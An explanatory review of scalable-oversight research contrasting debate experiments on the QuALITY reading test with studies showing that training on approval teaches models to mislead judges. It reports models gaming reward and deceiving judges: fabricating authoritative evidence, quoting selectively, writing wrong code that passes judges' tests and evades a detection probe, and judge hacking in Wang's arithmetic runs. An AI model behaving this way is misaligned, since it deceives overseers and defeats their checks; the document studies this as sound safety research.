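# Whether stronger AI models help or mislead weaker human judges

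## Stronger models, weaker judges and what the experiments measure

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more or argue better than they do. In a typical experiment, one or two AI models answer or argue about a question, and a judge with some handicap, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Two such studies used the same reading test, QuALITY, and their results seem to conflict. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that when two models argued for opposite answers, judges picked the right one more often as the models became more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human approval made a model hardly any better at the test but clearly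 better at getting people to accept its wrong answers.

The disagreement matters because developers train language models partly on human verdicts. They collect people's opinions of a model's responses and adjust the model to earn better ones, so the training is only as good as the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that for this practice to continue, verdicts must stay accurate even as models reach and pass human experts' level. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

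### The reading test

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts. About three quarters of the questions concern stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or very roughly 4,000 words. Paid writers read each text in full and then wrote questions with four options. Other readers answered the questions with no time limit, and a majority vote determined the correct answer. Another group had only 45 seconds per question and could see the text for 40 of them. Pang and colleagues marked a question HARD if most of this group got it wrong, and about half of the questions were marked this way. New readers with no time limit agreed with the answer key 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the HARD questions.

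The test suits oversight experiments because people nearly always answer correctly when they read the text attentively, but often don't when they skim it. An experimenter can therefore make a competent adult a weak judge by withholding the text or limiting the time to read it. Both 2024 studies also cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses will score 50%.

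One of the easier questions, "What is Russell's greatest fear?", will serve as an example from here on. The right answer is being lost and alone, and one of the wrong options is losing his mind.

### What "stronger" and "weaker" mean

Researchers call a model stronger than its judge for at least three different reasons, and the reasons can come apart.

A model may be stronger than its judge because it has more information, which is called an information asymmetry. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, the arguing models could read the story and the judge could not. The researchers say this was the only difference between strong and weak in their set-up. In some runs, GPT-4-Turbo did both the arguing and the judging.

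A model may be stronger than its judge because it has more general ability. Kenton and colleagues expected superhuman AI to eventually differ from people in reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge as well as access to documents, so they added tasks in which the judge sees the same material as the models. Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer, but their judges were worse at solving such problems. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% by itself and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The gaps were much smaller on programming problems, for instance 73.7% against 65.2% for a pair of Qwen models, so a "stronger" model may be far better than its judge or only slightly better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, picked debaters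 that beat the judges on general benchmarks. They prefer this to a gap in one resource, such as documents or tools, because it includes other skills, such as persuasion, though they concede it is a limited measure.

Finally, a model may have been optimised more for the judge's approval. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone selects or trains a model's output to win that approval, and it can increase without the model gaining knowledge or skill. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics, with another model's approval as the reward. Most of the judges were larger than the model being trained, some about 16 times larger, but the small models still learned to get more wrong answers accepted.

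"Weaker" also means different things in different studies. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study had no access to the text. Wen and colleagues gave their judges the text but only three minutes, when most people would need about 15 to read a QuALITY story. Elasky and colleagues' judges lacked skill. These handicaps probably call for different help. An accurate quotation can be very useful to a judge who cannot see the story, as can a pointer to the right paragraph for a judge who is short of time, but a judge who cannot follow a proof may gain nothing from seeing every line of it.

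The two 2024 studies differ in both their models and their judges. Khan and colleagues used well-informed models, with arguments selected for persuasiveness, and judges who could not see the story. Wen and colleagues used a small model, with 7 billion parameters, and judges who were short of time. That model was probably no better at reading than the judges were. The change between the study's two measurements was that the model had been trained for approval.

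### The set-ups

In a debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, who reads the exchange and decides. One model has to argue that Russell most fears being lost and alone, and the other that he most fears losing his mind. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debate lasts three rounds, both models write at the same time in each round, and both can quote the story. Some later studies use a proposer, which gives its own answer, and a critic, which assesses or attacks it.

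In consultancy, a single model with no opponent argues for one answer, such as that Russell fears losing his mind. In many versions, the judge can question the model before deciding. Experimenters often run each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so the judge cannot assume that it is telling the truth. Kenton and colleagues describe this setup as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, in which the feedback cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Everyday use is similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that somebody deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is listening to one model with nobody there to object.

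Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method. People compare two responses to the same prompt, for example two answers to the Russell question with supporting arguments, and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual assumption behind the scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

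$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The formula doesn't include truth, so a well-written case for "losing his mind" gets a high score if people like it. A reward model that is accurate on average can also go wrong when it is used to train a language model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, training pushes the language model towards the responses whose scores are too high.

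Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judges with an AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask the judge model for eight separate votes on each answer and use the share in favour as the reward, so six votes out of eight for "being lost and alone" would earn 0.75. Their judge is frozen, meaning that it does not learn while the other model trains against it, so any blind spots it has at the start remain throughout training.

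Best-of-N improves a model's output without any training. The model writes N responses, a scoring model ranks them, and only the top-ranked one is used. In a debate, the side is fixed, so a model assigned the answer "losing his mind" might write 16 arguments for it and submit the most persuasive. If the responses can give different answers, the ranking also determines which answer is chosen. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats this as a competition between the highest-scoring right responses and the highest-scoring wrong ones. When the scores of wrong responses spread widely enough, a larger N can make the chosen response more likely to be wrong.

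### What the experiments count

Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. Answer accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. Approval is the share of all answers that the judge accepts.

Two further measures describe the model's influence on the judge. Persuasiveness is how often a judge sides with a model, whether or not the model is right, so experimenters can measure it without an answer key. Truth advantage is how much more persuasive a model is when arguing for the correct answer than for a wrong one.

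Suppose a model answers 100 questions before training on a judge's approval and the same 100 afterwards. The numbers here are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 40 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 16 | 28 |
| Approval | 64% | 82% |
| Answer accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 70% |
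| Judge accuracy | 72% | 66% |

A developer who looks only at approval sees an 18-point improvement, but the model is right exactly as often as before. Judge accuracy falls by only 6 points, because the judge accepts 6 more right answers as well as 12 more wrong ones. If the judge had accepted all 60 right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, accuracy would have risen to 76% even though the false positive rate rose from 40% to 60%. This is one reason why several newer studies report statistics that account for both kinds of error, and why a single accuracy figure gives little indication of what a judge would teach a model.

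One of Wang's experiments produced a result much like the table. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a frozen judge with 7 billion. On 200 fresh problems, the model's accuracy was 61% both before training and after 150 steps, but the judge's acceptance of its answers rose from 66% to 78%. Among answers sampled for training, the false positive rate rose from 22% at the start to 54% late in the run. One problem asked for the total number of pictures that three children drew. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. When Wang ran the same training with correctness as the reward, accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the model did have room to improve.

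The two 2024 studies emphasize different measures. Khan and colleagues report judge accuracy because debaters who argue for assigned sides have no answers of their own. Wen and colleagues report approval alongside answer accuracy, but they also report how often their judges were wrong, which is 100% minus judge accuracy. The results move in opposite directions on this shared measure, so the different measures do not explain the conflict.

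### Known answers and AI judges

All of these measures except approval and persuasiveness need an answer key. This makes the experiments slightly odd, because anyone with a key could train on it and would not need a judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) therefore withhold the key from both the judge and the training in their main comparison, and use it only to measure the results. An older design, sandwiching, uses experts instead of a key. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes a process in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model and experts then check whether they succeeded.

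The drawback is that the experiments avoid the work that people most need help judging. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. On tasks like these, a developer could not even tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. Elasky and colleagues, who worked with code and logic puzzles, say it is still a hypothesis that their results carry over to such fuzzier tasks.

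Experiments often use AI judges in place of people because people are slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of paid judging for their human experiments. Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges in their 2024 study, which let them cover nine tasks with about five million model calls. In RLAIF, the AI judge is the one developers would really use, so it isn't a substitute for a person. But it is risky to draw conclusions about people from AI judges. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. Reading a debate made the people more accurate, while most of the AI judges improved little or got worse.

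## The case that stronger debaters make judges more accurate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, introduced the idea that two AI systems could help a weaker judge by arguing with each other. They started from the fact that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. People can show a machine how to sort photographs, and they can recognise a good backflip even if they can't show a robot how to do one. With a long proof or a complicated plan, they may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one even after an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle for them to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but it might be mistaken or lying, so the first system needs a chance to answer. The exchange may have to go on for several turns before a person can decide.

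### Why winning should favour the truth

Irving and colleagues propose a game in which two agents see a question and each give an answer. The agents take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which agent gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards the agents only for winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a liar will usually lose to an opponent who explains what is wrong, and agents that learn to win should tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

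Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has now heard the deciding fact without having to hear everything else that could be said about the two places. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a game of Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch to the end, count the score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

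Better debaters should therefore lead to better verdicts. A weak Alice might not think of the passport, or a weak Bob might not know about the express service, and the judge would then decide without a relevant fact. But this holds only if both sides improve together. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues address this by having a model debate a copy of itself.

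### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a computer program, $H$, that reads a statement and outputs true or false. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

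Working alone, such a judge can answer only the questions in the class P, which are the ones that a program can solve in polynomial time. If an agent can hand it a proposed solution, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. An opponent extends its reach further, because the judge can now rule on whether Alice has a claim that survives every objection Bob could make. With more turns, the question $q$ becomes

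$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge rules in her favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who should win from a given position in Go when the number of turns is limited.

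One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must also give a count for each half of the range. She says four up to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, where there are only two (11 and 13). Bob points to the upper half, so Alice has to split it and give two new counts, at least one of which must be too high. After four splits she is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that number. Doubling the range adds one split, so a range of a billion numbers takes about 30. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

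The proof assumes a judge that has limited time but never makes a mistake, and debaters that have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be good enough judges. For instance, people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a judge might keep believing a lie that fits their views, whatever the rebuttal. The researchers think that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve, but they leave open whether people reach that level. Below it, a stronger debater might just be better at finding the judge's weaknesses.

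They also admit that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They rely on the opposing debater to counter this danger, since it is just as capable and gains by exposing any trick. They also point out that ordinary training can teach a system to fool whatever scores it.

In the 2018 version of the argument, an honest debater might need an exponentially long computation to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed this weakness in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by designing debates that the honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a harder problem, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The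 opponent can only guess where to attack, so the lie is easier to tell than to refute. In the prime example, Bob could win only because he knew the true counts. Elasky and colleagues mention a 2025 design, prover-estimator debate, that aims to reduce this risk.

### The pixel experiment

Language models could not hold a sensible debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues' experiment used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The judge was a neural network that received only a few pixels of each picture. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels taken at random from the written strokes, and 48.2% of the time with four.

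In the debate version, two players saw the whole picture. The honest player named the true digit, the liar named a different one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen six (or four). The judge then chose between the two digits. Players could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. Before each move they ran 10,000 simulated continuations of the game and used the judge to score them, so both sides played close to their best. The researchers counted a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits would have beaten the honest player. The judge still chose the true digit for 88.9% of the pictures when it saw six pixels and 85.2% when it saw four.

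Part of this improvement comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the judge chose among all ten, and any mistake counted as a win for the liar. The judge was then right 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are easier to compare with the ones for random pixels, and are still 15.0 and 11.5 points higher.

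In the main version, most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. For example, a 5 could pass for an 8. The players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player couldn't point out the blank pixels where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment supports the claim that honesty has an advantage. But all the players were about equally strong, so it could not show whether judges do better as debaters improve.

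### A tournament of language models

Debates in words came later. In two early experiments on QuALITY, judges did not benefit significantly from reading one or two turns of debate between people, according to a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. A 2023 experiment had more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues then found a set-up in which AI debaters did help, and varied the debaters' strength to see how the judges' verdicts changed.

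In a debate about Russell's greatest fear, for instance, the judge has not seen the story and reads at most 900 words, up to 150 from each debater in each of the three rounds. A program checks every quotation against the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same instructions, whichever had the right answer. They used only HARD questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

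To get a wide range of strengths, the study used 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Many used best-of-N, in which the debater wrote up to 32 candidate arguments per round and GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, picked the one it rated most persuasive. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic model wrote up to 16 comments on a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft. A few combined the two methods. Best-of-N made debaters more persuasive than critique-and-refinement did, but the choice of model mattered most.

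The 20 debaters met in a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs players with similar records. There were four rounds, or 40 pairings. Each pair argued 291 questions twice, swapping sides in between so that neither gained from having the easier answer, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If debaters A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the share of debates that A should win is

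$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead raises the higher-rated debater's chance to 64%. The calculation uses only who won each debate, so it needs no answer key. Developers could therefore improve a debater on questions whose answers nobody knows, which is important to the case for debate.

Khan and colleagues used the answer key only at the next stage, when they had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions and counted how often the judge chose the right answer. Higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts, and the correlation was strong.

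Accuracy would obviously rise if a strong debater argued for the right answer and a weak one for the wrong answer. Here, however, both sides were always equally strong, so accuracy could rise only if the models improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues confirmed this by rating each debater separately in the two roles. The gap between its two ratings is its truth advantage, and the Elo formula links that gap directly to accuracy. If $E_C$ is a model's rating when it has the correct answer and $E_I$ its rating when it has the incorrect one, then in debates against itself

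$$\text{expected judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_I-E_C)/400}}$$

If the truth advantage is zero, judge accuracy is 50%, however strong the model is. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points.

Khan and colleagues report that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was 76% accurate with one of their strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. The same judge scored 48% without a debate, no better than guessing, and 92.5% with the full story, so the debate closed about 60% of the gap between those two scores. Stronger debaters probably helped partly because they used the story better. They gave more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters made up quotations more often.

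Arguments that GPT-4-Turbo had selected might have worked only on GPT-4-Turbo. To test this, Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the debates too. These judges were less accurate, but their accuracy also rose with the debaters' strength. The researchers also kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and had a different model, GPT-4-Base, select the arguments. Accuracy fell and depended less on the debaters' strength. Using the same model to select and judge the arguments had therefore made the judge more accurate, whereas judge hacking would have made it less accurate. However, picking the best of 32 arguments is probably much weaker optimization pressure than training. Having an opponent also mattered, because when models argued alone as consultants, the more persuasive ones made the judge less accurate.

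AI judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and going up to six did not help. This fits the 2018 theory poorly. In the theory, debate works because each side exposes the other's errors, which takes at least two rounds when both sides write at the same time. Kenton and colleagues suggest that pointing out an opponent's mistakes may bring no advantage on this test. The debates may have helped mainly by giving evidence from both sides to judges that had none.

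### People as judges

Khan and colleagues also ran a large study with human judges. They recruited 30 people, paid them $35 an hour and trained them on easier questions. They kept 21, based on how well each person agreed with the others and explained their decisions. They didn't select judges for accuracy, because they wanted a method that would work without an answer key. The test used 47 questions and produced 953 verdicts, about half on debates and half on consultancies. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 generated all the arguments.

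People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The 60% figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate.

The judges also stated how confident they were, and after a debate they tended to be right more often than their confidence implied. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. A developer could use the confidence ratings to set doubtful cases aside instead of training on them.

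In some debates, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. This made no difference to accuracy, which surprised Khan and colleagues because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

The researchers read every debate that people had misjudged. In 67% of these, the debater with the right answer had used its evidence poorly. Sometimes it repeated a quotation when the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question. The judge's inattention played a part in 25% (a mistake could have several causes). Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters were limiting the judges' accuracy, which is encouraging if debaters improve.

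There is less direct evidence that people judge better when debaters are stronger. In a separate experiment with 519 verdicts, people judged two weaker debaters: Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, rated 62 points below the debater in the main study, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated 201 points below it. People were less accurate with both than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy after a debate ranged from 86% to 92%. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, despite the 139-point gap in ratings. Those ratings came from AI judges, and Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people than persuade AI judges. The questions also differed between experiments, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy with the weaker debaters.

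### A smaller gain on other tasks

Khan and colleagues' study won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and its main trend encouraged supporters of debate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 experiment with skilled human debaters, described the trend as evidence that "if we keep optimizing the stronger AI, we'll be in good shape", but noted that results were disappointing on tasks where the judge had no hidden text to learn about.

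Those results came from Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study at Google DeepMind. In three of its nine tasks, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. These tasks used QuALITY questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of the difficult science test GPQA in which the debaters had an expert's explanation. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Those covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, academic knowledge, and the ordinary version of GPQA. The ninth task combined text with images.

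The researchers compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. The debaters met in 512 pairings and made only opening statements, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main judge. On the tasks with a text hidden from the judge, stronger debaters again led to more accurate verdicts. On the five closed tasks, where the judge saw everything, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters when the judges cannot get the information themselves.

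Kenton and colleagues found that every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, but this advantage grew with the debater's strength only on tasks with a text hidden from the judge. The results were broadly similar when the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 was the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe the effect as weakly promising and warn that the earlier finding may not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

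Best-of-4 raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mildly bad sign, because they treat best-of-N as a stand-in for training. Their version was weaker than Khan and colleagues'. It used 4 candidates instead of up to 32, and the debater's own model chose among them without trying to match the judge's preferences. The tournament also gave debate little chance to work as Irving and colleagues had intended. The main judge was as capable as the best debater, and the debaters gave only opening statements, so neither could rebut the other.

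### Hidden text, honest models and checkable quotations

Khan and colleagues caution that future models may surpass their judges in reasoning as well as in access to a text. When they paired GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, on questions where no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not improve the judge's accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also say that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without the quotation checker, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and a judge who had not read the real story could not tell. They expect useful debates on other subjects to need something similar, such as trusted sources or experimental data. Irving and colleagues made the same point in 2018 with the example of a coin toss, where debating whether it came up heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

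The models' earlier training may also have favoured the truth. Developers had trained them with RLHF, which encourages honesty, and models assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded. If a debater always conceded when it was wrong, judges would be perfectly accurate, but the debater would be useless on questions where it did not know the answer itself. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned the debaters' instructions to win debates, not to raise judges' accuracy, and chose tempting wrong answers that a model could plausibly defend. They still don't know whether debate would work with deceptive models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reported that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. This fits the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although a model can believe something false.

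Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters on a judge's verdicts. Neither 2024 study did this, but later experiments have. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, both debaters start from the same model and learn from a judge that is not updated during training.

The AI models in these studies are also old. Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the percentages measure only what those older models could do. Today's debaters may choose better quotations. But newer judges do not all benefit from debate. In one of Carro and colleagues' 2026 comparisons, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

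## The case that training on human approval teaches models to mislead

People approve of an answer when it looks right to them. Most answers that look right are right, so rewarding a model for approval should mostly make it more accurate. Wen and colleagues worry about the exceptions. They cite Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A judge who is fairly good at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones may be much worse at it after the model is trained for approval.

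They see some irony in this, because developers use RLHF to keep models under control, and it might wrongly convince them that they have succeeded. When a model games its score, developers can usually tell by reading a few of its outputs. But if the model has learned to fool people, its outputs may fool the developers too.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between three rewards.

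$R^*$ is true correctness. For the question about Russell's greatest fear, $R^*$ is 1 if the model answers "being lost and alone" and 0 if it answers "losing his mind". Finding $R^*$ usually takes several experts with unlimited time, which is too expensive for large-scale training.

$R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating given by an individual judge with limited time, and equals 1 if the judge accepts the answer. Such judges take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve of assertive, flattering or long answers even when those answers are flawed.

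$R^{\text{train}}$ is the cheap automatic substitute that training uses, typically a reward model.

It helps to think of the training reward as correctness plus an error:

$$R^{\text{train}} = R^* + e$$

Training raises the sum of $R^*$ and $e$, regardless of which one increases. If the model can learn to answer correctly more often, much of the gain may come from $R^*$; otherwise, all of it has to come from $e$, which means the model gives wrong answers that score well.

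Many such errors are easy for people to spot. Wen and colleagues mention a model that learned to write barely readable summaries that got high automatic scores. They were interested in errors that people share with the reward. This is a harder test because the human judges take no part in the model's training, so whatever the model learns about getting a high reward has to carry over to them. Wen and colleagues expected it to carry over because a reward model trained on people's ratings probably picks up their weaknesses too.

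Wen and colleagues call this behaviour "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". In most earlier work on misleading models, researchers had told the model to deceive people, trained it on bad examples or given it a reward designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training would also make models mislead people.

### How the study worked

The study had a reading task and a programming task, each with a model of about 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers first trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to imitate 531 answers and arguments from the 2023 debate experiment with skilled human debaters. The model then chose between the two options for a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate model solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. Each puzzle comes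 with about 34 unit tests (sample inputs with known correct outputs), and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

These starting models then went through reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for RLHF. There were three set-ups, each with a different reward:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The verdicts came from Khan and colleagues' debate study, so the same judges whose accuracy supports the case for debate also supplied the reward here.
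- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' replies to their prompt and pick the better one.
- For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward matched the judges' later verdicts about as well as the judges matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

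People then judged outputs that the models had produced before and after this training. The reading judges were 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming judges were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, for example by agreeing with everything the model said. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and did not know which model they were judging.

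Each task had 250 questions. Judges rated their confidence that the output was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as a rejection.

### More approval, more mistakes

Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them, and judges made more mistakes.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
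|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rise therefore can't be due to the trained model failing on different questions, where mistakes might have been harder to spot.

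The other two columns also show roughly where the extra approval came from. If correctness had not changed, the increase in wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers, would be half the sum of the rises in approval and the error rate. Correctness did rise slightly, so the figures that follow are approximate. On programming, judges accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and the same number of right ones, so the whole gain in approval came from mistakes. With the general reading reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers per 100 and 1 more right one. With the task-specific reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones.

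The reading judges did poorly even before the training, with error rates above 40% on two-option questions. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who judged a single model's arguments without being able to read the story were wrong only 22% of the time. But the two groups judged different models and questions, and Khan and colleagues' judges could trust quotations that a program had verified. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, though part of it may come from counting "unsure" as a rejection, and therefore as a mistake whenever the answer was right.

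### What made the wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues also compared the outputs with the judges' explanations of their verdicts. On the reading task, the models already made up evidence before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other option. After training, the made-up evidence looked relevant and authoritative. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also quoted real passages selectively, which could mislead even judges who looked them up. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which judges noticed.

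On the programming task, wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed a judge's first test, while those from the trained model could pass all of a judge's tests, typically three to five, even when they failed most of the APPS tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first. Judges who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their tests, and the reward had imitated that kind of check.

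Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Their probe did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### Checks on the result

The error rate rose for most judges in every set-up, so a few gullible judges probably don't explain the result. It rose for 71% of judges on reading with the task-specific reward, 76% on reading with the general reward, and 90% on programming. The rise was statistically significant in all three set-ups, though only just on programming (p = 0.049), which had ten judges.

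The programming results count against another possible explanation, that judges put less effort into the trained models' answers. Judges spent slightly longer on those answers (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The evidence is weaker for the reading task because judges used the full three minutes for both models, so the timings couldn't have shown a difference in effort.

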